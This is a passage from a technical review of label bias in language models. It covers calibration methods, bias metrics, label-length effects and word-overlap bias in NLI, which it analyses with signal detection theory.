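The test's result depends on the placeholder. Zhao and colleagues tried nine choices. On film reviews, correction raised accuracy from 66.5% to between 69.1% (with "the") and 79.4% (with "the man."). On news topics, it raised accuracy from 48.5% to between 57.3% (with "abc") and 66.5% (with their usual three placeholders). Every placeholder helped, so all of them captured some real preference, but their estimates of its size differed.

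"N/A" also introduces its own bias. Fei and colleagues found that using it to correct for label bias made GPT-J favour "positive" on reviews, and that a longer string of "N/A" made this worse. The correction lowers the score of whichever label the placeholder favours, so GPT-J had probably treated "N/A" as slightly negative. Using the same number of random English words did not cause this bias.

Content-free inputs cause a worse problem in tasks with two sentences. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the model favours "entailment" when "N/A" fills both slots, plausibly because the two texts are identical. In NLI, "N/A" does follow from "N/A", so the answer is arguably correct and shows no label prior. It may also reflect a tendency to infer entailment from shared words, which is a feature-triggered bias.

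Putting different random words in the two slots avoids the match, but it makes the texts unrelated, so the right answer becomes "neutral" or "not entailment". *Batch Calibration* reports that random words failed on QNLI too. An NLI label describes how two texts are related, and any two texts are related in some way, so no pair is truly free of content. The best a researcher can do is try matching, mismatched and empty pairs and see whether the model favours the same label in all of them.

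Using many more placeholders at least reduces the influence of any odd one. In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) had GPT-4 write about 1,000 meaningless inputs, from strings of symbols to sentences such as "This is an example sentence." They then used BERT's next-sentence prediction to select the 800 that led most naturally into the rest of the prompt.

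They then changed the model itself instead of its outputs. Each layer of RoBERTa-large adds fixed offsets to its results, and these offsets make up about 0.1% of the model's parameters. He and colleagues adjusted only the offsets, to bring the average label probabilities for the meaningless inputs closer to an even split. Part of the quantity that they minimised is the distance of that average from an even split over K labels:

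distance = −log K − (1/K) × sum over labels of log(average P(label))

The distance is 0 for an even split and 0.087 for a split of 0.7 and 0.3. The other part is the same distance computed for each input and then averaged. When they had no labelled data, the researchers stopped training after a single batch of 32 inputs, because longer training eventually made the model worse at the real tasks.

On eight sentiment and topic datasets, RoBERTa-large scored 44.3 on average without worked examples. Dividing the output probabilities raised this to 51.1, and adjusting the offsets raised it to 54.0. Adjusting the offsets for one task changed scores on unrelated tasks only slightly, with losses of at most two points, so RoBERTa probably has many separate preferences, each tied to particular label words, rather than one general preference behind all its answers.

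### Averaging over real inputs

A researcher with unlabelled examples of the task can do without placeholders. In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales average the model's predictions over real inputs and compare the average with the share of each label that they expect. Their method, prior matching, finds a weight α for each label such that:

average over inputs of [ α(label) × P(label | input) / sum over all labels of α × P ] = expected share of the label

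If the labels are equally common, the expected shares are all 1/K. The method needs no labelled data, only the assumption about the shares.

They tested it on Flan-T5 large, a Google model with instruction tuning, using six templates and 64 sets of label words for NLI:

| Flan-T5 large, average accuracy | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| Divided by the probabilities for an empty input | 75.2% | 66.1% |
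| Prior matching | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| Best weights, found with labelled data | 79.4% | 70.8% |

On SNLI, the model's raw probabilities were too high for the entailment and contradiction words, so it chose "neutral" too rarely. Correcting this recovered over 30 percentage points. The correction worked almost as well with the empty input as with real ones, so a placeholder can work for sentence pairs in at least some models.

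However, Flan-T5's instruction tuning covered similar tasks, so the table shows nothing about a preference from pre-training. Llama 2 7B Chat gained much less on SNLI, rising from 35.1% with raw probabilities to 42.8% with the best possible weights. When a model can barely do the task, removing its label preference leaves answers that are close to random.

Real inputs, unlike placeholders, can contain features that trigger a particular label. If a model answers "entailment" whenever the sentences share many words, a test set full of such pairs will raise its average for entailment, and prior matching would treat this as a general preference for the label. A preference that appears with real pairs but not with any placeholder therefore suggests a feature-triggered bias.

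The choice of expected shares raises the objection mentioned earlier for factual prompts, that a preference is an error only if it differs from the true frequencies. If 70% of the pairs in some application really are entailments, a prior of 0.7 for entailment is correct, and forcing it down to 0.5 will cause mistakes. Liusie and colleagues' derivation allows for this, because it makes each weight proportional to

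true share of the label / model's prior for the label

In the earlier example, a true share of 0.7 would make both weights equal. The reading would stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the model would correctly keep its answer of entailment.

The objection therefore applies to the target of equal probability for every label, not to the method. It also matters less for finding where a bias came from than for improving a classifier, because a model that favors entailment learned to do so somewhere, whether or not that bias suits the test.

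With two labels, all of these corrections have the same form. As *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* sets out for several of them, the classifier predicts "positive" if the log-odds of "positive" for the input exceed a reference value *c*. The methods differ only in where *c* comes from:

| Method | What the reference value comes from | Main risk when measuring a prior |
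|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | a few placeholders such as "N/A" | the placeholder favours a label |
| Domain-context calibration | random words from the task's texts | in sentence pairs, unrelated texts are evidence against entailment |
| Batch calibration | the average over a batch of real inputs | features of the inputs count as a label preference |

### Scoring the size of the bias

Accuracy is an indirect measure of label bias, since a correction can raise accuracy and leave much of the bias in place. Reif and Schwartz therefore scored the bias itself. Their first measure uses probabilities:

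BiasScore = ½ × sum over labels of | average P(label) − 1/K |

BiasScore uses probabilities averaged first over the items with each true label and then over the labels, so an unbalanced test set does not affect the result. A score of 0 means that the average probabilities are equal across labels.

Their second measure, the relative standard deviation (RSD), uses the model's actual answers. It compares the accuracy on items of each true label with the overall accuracy:

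RSD = √( average over labels of (accuracy on the label − overall accuracy)² ) / overall accuracy

A model can have a low BiasScore and a high RSD. Suppose it gives "yes" 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on every item of a balanced test. Its BiasScore is 0.05, but its RSD is 1 because it always answers "yes", getting every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong. If further training raised its probability for "yes" to 0.95 on every item, its BiasScore would rise to 0.45, while its answers, and therefore its RSD, would stay the same.

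In the Llama 2 models, instruction tuning lowered the RSD but often raised the BiasScore, so whether tuning appears to reduce or increase label bias depends on the measure. With two worked examples or none, all the Llama 2 models had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models were around 0.9. Eight examples brought the RSD down to about 0.4, and more examples hardly lowered it further.

One weakness of RSD is that it is also high when the items of one label are harder. Counting how often the model gives each answer would reveal whether it overuses a label. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of reporting the lower of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" items. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on average but 0% by this measure.

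Reif and Schwartz also found that the content-free correction brought little or no gain in accuracy and substantially increased the bias of instruction-tuned models. They suspect that strings such as "N/A" are too unlike the carefully written inputs used in instruction tuning. If so, the content-free test may be less reliable after tuning than before, which complicates comparing the two stages.

### Label preferences in current models

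In *RBCorr*, published in February 2026, Bhatt and Ivanova tested six base models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, along with their instruction-tuned versions. The models preferred "No" on yes-no questions and "1" on NLI questions, but their answers to four-way multiple-choice questions were spread fairly evenly across the options.

They scored the bias as the distance between the model's share of each answer and an even split, calculated like BiasScore but from answers instead of probabilities. The results for the smaller Llama 3.1 show how much it varies:

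| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no, understanding short stories (bAbI) | 0.410 | 0.131 |
| Yes-no, everyday situations (EWoK) | 0.305 | 0.122 |
| Yes-no, arithmetic | 0.203 | 0.159 |
| Yes-no, properties of things (COMPS) | 0.185 | 0.036 |
| NLI (SNLI) | 0.333 | 0.305 |
| NLI (MNLI) | 0.331 | 0.221 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 0.146 | 0.068 |
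| Multiple choice, humanities | 0.125 | 0.086 |

The instruction-tuned version was less biased in every row, and larger versions were usually less biased across all the models. Instruction tuning helped least on SNLI. These results suggest that much of the preference existed before tuning and that tuning reduced it.

The models' preferences do not match what the two worked examples in these prompts would be expected to produce. In the yes-no prompts, the first example's answer was "No" and the second's was "Yes", so a tendency to repeat the latest answer would have favoured "Yes". In the NLI prompt, the example answers were "0" and "2", yet the models favoured "1".

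The model may prefer the digit "1" itself, and it is also unclear which label it stood for. The printed prompt defines "1" as neutral, but the description of the method lists the labels in a different order.

Their own correction subtracts each answer's average log-probability over about 100 labelled, balanced items. On the bAbI questions, this raised the base model's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%, while the content-free correction reached only 70.8%. On multiple-choice questions, the content-free correction lowered the base model's accuracy by about 10 to 14 points and greatly increased its bias. On MNLI, it raised accuracy by 8.7 points but left the bias score practically unchanged, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to bias.

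Bhatt and Ivanova then checked whether a correction from one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10% of transfers between prompts or between models of the same family. A label prior therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the dataset together, so testing whether fine-tuning changed it requires keeping the prompt and the test items the same.

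*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) also supports this. It compares two wordings of a question, one in which "yes" affirms a statement and one in which "no" does, much like the swap of label words described earlier. With plain questions, the models preferred "no" in every combination of model and language. On average, they affirmed a statement 22 percentage points less often when "yes" was the affirming answer than when "no" was. But the size of the preference varied between combinations, and with negative questions its direction changed in 19 of 48 cases.

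*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* finds an extreme preference for "yes" in some current models and for "no" in others. These models include reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The preference for "No" in *RBCorr* therefore does not hold for language models in general.

### Labels of several tokens

The content-free correction can fail badly when labels differ in length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, tested it on eight datasets with labels such as "very positive" and "Business & Finance". They used the probability of the whole label. Zhao and colleagues had used only the first token, which would not distinguish "very positive" from "very negative".

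| Llama 3.1 8B without worked examples | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 30.6 |
| Length correction alone | 24.9 |
| Content-free correction alone | 5.7 |
| Length correction, then content-free correction | 46.7 |

The content-free correction fails because it favors labels whose probability rises by a larger factor, and long labels can rise by far larger factors than short ones. A one-token label with a content-free probability of 0.5 can at most double. A ten-token label may start at one in a trillion, and if the input makes each token twice as likely, the label's probability rises 1,024-fold. Dividing by the content-free probability then gives the long label the higher score, even though the model would almost never produce it.

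Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense show this by adding the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth label to a sentiment task. The content-free correction raised that label's probability from about one in a hundred trillion to 0.99.

Their solution is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities before dividing. For a label of *n* tokens:

score(label) = P(label | input)^(1/n) / P(label | placeholder)^(1/n)

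With this score, the Dickens passage fell to 0.04 and the right answer, "very positive", rose to 0.81. The geometric mean alone favours labels whose later tokens are easy to predict, such as "contradiction" in the earlier example. Dividing by the geometric mean for the placeholder largely cancels this advantage.

The figure of 5.7 applies to this whole-label version of the correction, not to the original with one-token labels. It is another reason to choose one-token label words, because differences between the measured priors of longer labels may reflect only their lengths.

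### From a measured prior to its origin

If a label prior persists across placeholders and prompts, it is in the model tested. If that model was trained only to predict words in ordinary text, as RoBERTa was, pre-training must have produced the prior. The measurement does not show which texts were responsible, or whether the cause was a word's frequency, its usual neighbours or something else. If the model is Flan-T5 or Llama 2 Chat, the prior could equally come from instruction tuning, and only measuring the corresponding base model can help to distinguish the two sources.

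Some of a base model's preferences may come from another model's post-training. Gupta and colleagues point out that the developers of Qwen 2.5 used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter its pre-training data and to write some of it. A preference for "No" from an earlier model's post-training could have entered Qwen 2.5 through that data. This may also explain why Qwen 2.5 was the only family in their study whose base model often followed misleading cues.

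Work by He and colleagues gives some evidence on whether a prior from pre-training still matters after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large through a prompt, with 16 labelled examples per label. The original model scored 77.1 on average, and the model whose offsets they had adjusted beforehand scored 79.3. The starting preference therefore seems to have had a small effect on the finished classifier. But 16 examples per label is very little training, and He and colleagues report only the classifier's scores, not which labels it overused.

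## Testing whether a feature of the input triggers a label: the case of word overlap

A placeholder such as "N/A" can expose a label prior, but not a bias that depends on what the input contains. To detect a bias triggered by a feature, a researcher has to compare the model's answers to inputs with and without the feature, and check that the difference is not simply due to different correct answers. Word overlap in NLI is a good example because researchers measured the bias both before and after fine-tuning. Most of that work dates from 2019 to 2022 and concerns BERT and RoBERTa, but the methods apply to any model that takes a prompt.

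### Overlap as a number, and a test built around it

Rajaee and colleagues define overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

overlap = number of hypothesis words found in the premise / number of words in the hypothesis

The overlap ratio ignores word order, so "The actor paid the judge" has an overlap of 1 with "The actor was paid by the judge", even though the second sentence does not entail the first. "A couple sits in the grass" does entail "People are outside", but their overlap is 0.

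McCoy and colleagues built their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), entirely from pairs with an overlap of 1. They wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. The templates fall into three groups:

| Group | How the hypothesis relates to the premise | Example without entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | the same words, rearranged | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
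| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical part of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

HANS uses nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model cannot find the answer by comparing how plausible the hypotheses are. It also merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses, and only separate scores for the two labels can distinguish them.

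People find HANS fairly hard but show no such bias. Crowd workers correctly labeled 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%.

### HANS before and after fine-tuning

Utama and colleagues gave HANS to four pre-trained models with the fill-in-the-blank prompt described earlier. They then fine-tuned the models on MNLI through the same prompt and tested them again. The figures after fine-tuning are medians over five random samples of 512 examples per label:

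| Model | MNLI, zero-shot | MNLI, fine-tuned | HANS, zero-shot | HANS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1% | 84.3% | 62.6% | 54.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 74.4% | 58.1% | 49.9% |
| BERT-large | 45.3% | 70.9% | 55.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-base | 43.5% | 63.2% | 55.9% | 50.1% |

After fine-tuning, all four models were much better at MNLI and worse at HANS. On the lexical overlap group, RoBERTa-large scored 100% on entailed pairs and below 10% on non-entailed pairs. Utama and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pre-training. They point out that the zero-shot model did better on HANS than on MNLI, but this comparison is misleading because guessing gives 50% on HANS and only about 33% on MNLI.

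To limit the damage, they added a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights:

loss = α × (error on the labelled examples) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × sum over weights of (weight − pre-trained value)²

They set λ to 5,000 and let α rise during training, so the pull towards the old weights was strongest at the start. With this penalty, RoBERTa-large scored 60.2% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. It kept most of its zero-shot score on HANS, with a loss of 1.6 points on MNLI.

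This fits the view that the bias arises as the weights change, though a penalty on every change would help preserve the zero-shot behaviour whatever the cause. Changing fewer weights did not always help. Freezing the lower 18 layers raised the HANS score to 61.6%, but on a similar test for models trained on SNLI, it lowered the score to 45.3%, from 50.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

Rajaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT and reported the two labels separately. The zero-shot model got 57.5% of entailed pairs and 53.1% of non-entailed pairs right. After fine-tuning on 32 examples per label, it got 98.3% of entailed pairs and 3.3% of non-entailed pairs right. The fine-tuned model scored 46.9% on MNLI, where answering "entailment" to everything would score about 35%, so its new preference for "entailment" was tied at least partly to overlap. They concluded that the word-overlap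 bias does not stem from pre-training.

### Did BERT get worse at the task, or readier to say "entailment"?

A model can lose accuracy on non-entailed pairs because it can no longer tell them from entailed ones, or because it now needs less evidence to answer "entailment". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, measures these separately. It starts from two rates:

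- The *hit rate* H is the share of entailed pairs that the model labels "entailment".
- The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of non-entailed pairs that the model labels "entailment". It equals 100% minus the accuracy on those pairs.

The theory assumes that each pair gives the model some amount of evidence for entailment, and that the model answers "entailment" when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of pair, with the same spread for both. Let z turn a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

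d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

*Discriminability*, d', is the distance between the two curves. It is 0 if the model cannot tell the pairs apart. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the model answers "entailment" too readily.

For the zero-shot BERT, H is 57.5% and F is 46.9%. The positions are 0.19 and −0.08, so d' is 0.27 and c is −0.06. The same calculation for all of Rajaee and colleagues' averages gives:

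| Examples per label | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5% | 53.1% | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| 16 | 73.2% | 34.4% | 0.22 | −0.51 |
| 32 | 98.3% | 3.3% | 0.28 | −1.98 |
| 64 | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.22 | −2.40 |
| 128 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.00 | −3.09 |
| 256 | 98.1% | 3.3% | 0.24 | −1.96 |
| 512 | 100% | 0.1% | undefined | undefined |

Fine-tuning moved BERT's threshold far but hardly changed its ability to tell the pairs apart, which was already poor. RoBERTa-large may have changed in the same way. If its threshold was neutral before fine-tuning, its score of 62.6% corresponds to a d' of 0.64. Moving the threshold c to −1.4 with the same d' would lower the score to about 55%, which is what Utama and colleagues found. A shift in threshold could therefore explain their results without any loss of knowledge.

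The values of d' are rough because they come from averages over three runs that differed widely. With 16 examples per label, the standard deviation was 16.5 points for entailed pairs and 13.9 for the others. When rates are near 100%, even small differences in them change d' considerably. With 32 examples, moving the hit rate up or down by its standard deviation of 1.2 points would put d' anywhere between 0.06 and 0.74. The shift in c is much too large to be explained by this variation.

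The result was different when Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in the standard way on all of MNLI, a far larger training set. BERT then labeled 98.5% of entailed and 29.3% of non-entailed HANS pairs correctly, which gives a d' of 1.63 and a c of −1.36. The crowd workers' scores give a d' of 1.41 and a c of 0.03. Judged by d', the fully trained BERT could tell the pairs apart at least as well as the crowd workers could. It scored 12 points lower overall because its threshold favored the entailment label too strongly.

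MNLI itself could explain roughly where that threshold ended up. In McCoy and colleagues' count, 2,158 of the 2,419 training pairs with full overlap support the overlap rule. If the labels in a test have those proportions, the threshold that minimises errors is:

best c = log(non-entailed pairs / entailed pairs) / d' = log(261 / 2,158) / 1.63 = −1.30

BERT's −1.36 is close to this. The match may be partly luck, since the result depends on how overlapping pairs are counted. But the formula also explains why the bias was more extreme after little training. When d' is close to 0, the best threshold is so extreme that the model should always give the more common label.

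### The opposite bias at low overlap

HANS covers only one end of the scale. To see the rest, Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI, on the whole of SNLI, divided into seven levels of overlap. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and d' and c follow from them:

| Overlap | BERT, entailed pairs right | BERT, non-entailed pairs right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
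| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 1.64 | −1.93 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 2.42 | −0.26 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 2.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 2.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 2.03 | 0.64 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 1.98 | 0.85 |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 1.96 | 0.69 |

When few words overlapped, BERT missed almost half of the entailments. Rajaee and colleagues call this the *reverse bias*. RoBERTa had a weaker reverse bias and got 68.6% of entailed pairs right at the overlap level just above zero.

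As overlap falls below 0.8, BERT's d' stays close to 2 while c climbs from 0.02 to 0.85. The model distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs about equally well at all of these levels, but its threshold for predicting entailment rose as the overlap fell. The strong bias towards entailment is almost confined to full overlap. Even at 0.8 to 1, BERT got 83% of the non-entailed pairs right. Testing only on HANS would show the extreme case but miss the gradual shift across the rest of the scale.

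Methods for removing the bias had the same blind spot. Rajaee and colleagues tried three of them:

- *Longer training* ran for 20 passes over the data instead of three.
- *Retraining on forgotten examples* gave the finished model extra training on pairs that a simpler model had never learned, or had learned once and then forgotten.
- *A product of experts* trained the main model together with a weak one that picks up shortcuts, so that the main model had less reason to learn them.

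On HANS, the product of experts brought BERT's c from −1.36 to −0.13 but also nearly halved d', from 1.63 to 0.88. Retraining on forgotten examples brought c to −0.62 and left d' at 1.54. At low overlap, none of the three methods improved on ordinary fine-tuning.

### What the zero-shot result leaves open

Rajaee and colleagues base their conclusion about pre-training on one row of figures. Zero-shot BERT got 55.3% of HANS right overall, barely better than guessing, and 42.0% of MNLI. A bias in judging entailment is hard to detect in a model that barely treats the prompt as a question about entailment.

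A more serious problem is that HANS has no variation in overlap. Zero-shot BERT answered "entailment" on 52% of HANS pairs, but how often it would have done so with less overlap is unknown. Suppose it had a general preference for "no" and a strong tendency to say "yes" when words overlap. On HANS, the two could cancel out:

| Overlap | "Entailment" answers, no overlap bias | "Entailment" answers, strong overlap bias and a preference for "no" |
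|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 15% |
| Half | 52% | 30% |
| Full (HANS) | 52% | 52% |

These figures are invented, but both columns fit the HANS result equally well. Rajaee and colleagues had the seven levels of SNLI available but reported no zero-shot results for them. The origin of the reverse bias is therefore untested, and that of the ordinary bias is only partly tested.

Even the zero point of c is a choice, because the prompt has three label words and HANS has two labels. If the most likely word decides the answer, a model that chose at random among "yes", "maybe" and "no" would answer "entailment" a third of the time, so answering "entailment" 52% of the time would show a clear preference for it.

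Rajaee and colleagues also used only one template and one set of label words. Utama and colleagues tested four combinations of template and label words, and the HANS score fell after fine-tuning with all four, to between 52.7% and 56.0%. However, these are overall scores, so they do not show whether the zero-shot models favoured a label.

In the few-shot experiments, a random sample of 32 pairs per label, 96 in all, would usually contain at most one pair with full overlap, because such pairs make up only 0.6% of MNLI by McCoy and colleagues' count. BERT must therefore have learned to answer "entailment" at full overlap mostly from pairs with partial overlap. The labelled data can associate shared words with entailment, but how far a model generalizes that association from 96 examples depends on the model. So even a bias that appears only after fine-tuning can depend on which pre-trained model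 the developer started from.

Rajaee and colleagues drew the examples for each label evenly from four levels of overlap, so that the amount of overlap no longer predicted the label. With 512 balanced examples per label, BERT still got 86.8% of entailed and 15.8% of non-entailed HANS pairs right. The bias (c = −1.06) was smaller than without balancing but still large. Runs differed by 10.8 points on entailed pairs and 16.5 on non-entailed pairs, and the results did not improve steadily with more data.

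The model may still have learned the remaining bias from the balanced data, so the bias did not necessarily come from pre-training. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn from such pairs that full overlap means entailment unless the premise contains "not". That rule fails on HANS, where the non-entailed pairs depend on word order, clause structure and words such as "if" and "or".

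Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found this kind of leftover bias on a larger scale. They studied single words that predict a label. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 training pairs with other labels. They reweighted the training examples to make thousands of such words less predictive, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on them. The models still did better on test items where a word came with its usual label.

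The same happened in models with no pre-training, so a bias that survives balancing does not have to come from pre-training. Serrano and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that reweighting made single words less predictive but pairs of words more predictive. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, had already found that adding examples that break the overlap pattern reduces the bias only slightly, and that even many of them do not eliminate it.

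### What pre-training makes easy to learn

MNLI can teach the overlap bias without any help from pre-training: three of the four biased models in McCoy and colleagues' original experiment had trained on MNLI alone. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT with a copy that started from random weights. They fine-tuned every model on all of MNLI:

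| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text, and it scored better on HANS. If pre-training were the main source of the bias, one would expect RoBERTa to score worse.

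Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement to pre-training, which they say helps models learn from the few counterexamples in MNLI. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap, more than McCoy and colleagues had found. When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most overlap, HANS scores fell. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models did no better than chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

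Rajaee and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this but is compatible with it. When they left similar pairs out of the extra training on forgotten examples, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs fell only from 55.9% to about 50%. But their model had already trained on all of MNLI, including the counterexamples.

Other changes to the task data also had large effects on the same pre-trained model. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS, but it did not always generalise to kinds of sentence that they had held back. It scored 0% on one of these, entailed pairs with a passive premise. *UNMASK* combines a product of experts with an automatic search for shortcuts in the training data. This raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%, though the runs differed by almost 19 points, and lowered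 its MNLI accuracy by about one point.

These experiments show that the task data largely determine how strong the bias is. They do not explain why a model picks up overlap so readily when BERT also encodes who did what to whom, which would be enough to label most of these pairs correctly. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that which feature a model uses depends on how easily the model can pick it up after pre-training and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the easier feature.

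They distinguish a *target feature*, which always determines the label, from a *spurious feature*, which usually goes with it. To measure how easily a model picks up a feature, they trained a classifier to detect it and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct answers with the classifier's help. If the classifier learns quickly, the number is small. The ratio that matters is:

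relative ease of the target = bits for the spurious feature / bits for the target feature

The first experiments used a small network without pre-training and sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the 2 once one example in a thousand contradicted it. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, which took about a thousand times as many bits as the spurious feature, the network kept using the 2 even when many examples contradicted it.

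Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pre-trained models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In one of their 20 datasets, the target feature was a verb that agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to score above 0.99. The easier the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

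Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that ease of learning is the cause. Their measure of ease is also somewhat circular, because they let the whole model change while they trained the classifier to detect a feature, which makes the measure itself a result of fine-tuning. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, provide more direct evidence because they pre-trained versions of RoBERTa on different amounts of text. They then fine-tuned these models on data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. Even the models with little pre-training could represent both kinds of feature, but a preference for the grammatical rule began to emerge only with more than a billion words of pre-training, and it grew with more text.

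Models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples also seem to prefer features that are easy to learn, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023).

In the case of word overlap, pre-training affects how sensitive a model is to shared words compared with grammatical roles, and the labelled examples teach it to associate shared words with the label "entailment". If most of the overlapping pairs in MNLI had been labelled "contradiction", and such pairs had made up most of the dataset, the same sensitivity would presumably have produced the opposite bias. A zero-shot probe can detect an existing link between overlap and a label, but not how readily a model would learn one.

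### Single words as triggers

A researcher can also add a feature to an input and see whether the model's answer changes. Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) did this with single words in *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*. They took 400 words labeled neutral in a standard word list, and 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews, and designed two tests around the prompt "It was ____".

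The *association test* puts the prompt after each review and records the probability that the model fills the blank with the neutral word. A word counts as negative if its average probability after negative reviews exceeds its average after positive ones by a set margin, such as half a standard deviation. The *shift test* appends several copies of the neutral word to each review and compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. A word counts as negative if adding it makes the model classify more positive reviews as negative.

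Garg and colleagues report that 39.25% of the neutral words showed a bias. The share varies greatly with the test:

| Share of the 400 neutral words | Association test, positive | Association test, negative | Shift test, positive | Shift test, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, pre-trained | 0.75% | 17.0% | 57% | 31% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 1.75% | 36.2% | 44.5% | 17.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, pre-trained | 0.25% | 12.5% | 63.2% | 23.2% |
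| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 1.25% | 29.5% | 44.5% | 44.8% |

The association figures use the margin of half a standard deviation, and the shift figures use five copies of the word. Garg and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can increase an existing bias. The association test supports this, but in the shift test the share of biased words in RoBERTa-base fell from 88% to 62% after fine-tuning. The shift test probably also counts very small changes in accuracy, since it flagged 88% of supposedly neutral words.

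Some of the words on the list, such as "deadly", "sleepy" and "vanilla", are not neutral in a review. "Cheese", which the association test marks as negative, is close to "cheesy", a word critics use for bad films. The tests also depend on one template. Garg and colleagues tried "the review was ____" and "I ____ it", but found that the extra words dominated the prediction.

Even so, the shift test has an advantage over HANS because it compares the same review with and without the feature. It also fits the signal detection scheme. If a word makes the model misjudge more positive reviews and fewer negative ones, it has moved the threshold. If the model misjudges more of both, the word has made positive and negative reviews harder to tell apart without biasing the model towards either label.

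### A test that covers the whole range of overlap

The gaps in the BERT experiments suggest a better test of whether a pre-trained model already links word overlap to entailment. The researcher sorts NLI pairs by overlap, as Rajaee and colleagues did with SNLI, and takes equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs at each level. Pair lengths should be similar across levels, because short hypotheses tend to have more overlap. The researcher then tests the base model on all the pairs, using the two dozen prompts recommended earlier.

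For each prompt and level, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate give a value of c. These values separate two biases that HANS confuses:

label prior = average of c over all levels

overlap bias = c at no overlap − c at full overlap

For BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the SNLI figures give an overlap bias of 0.69 − (−1.93) = 2.62. If the base model's value is close to 0 in nearly all prompts, pre-training did not create a link that prompts can detect between overlap and the label. If the value is clearly positive, the link existed before fine-tuning. With 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs per level and rates near 50%, the standard error of c is about 0.03, so sampling error would not hide even a modest bias.

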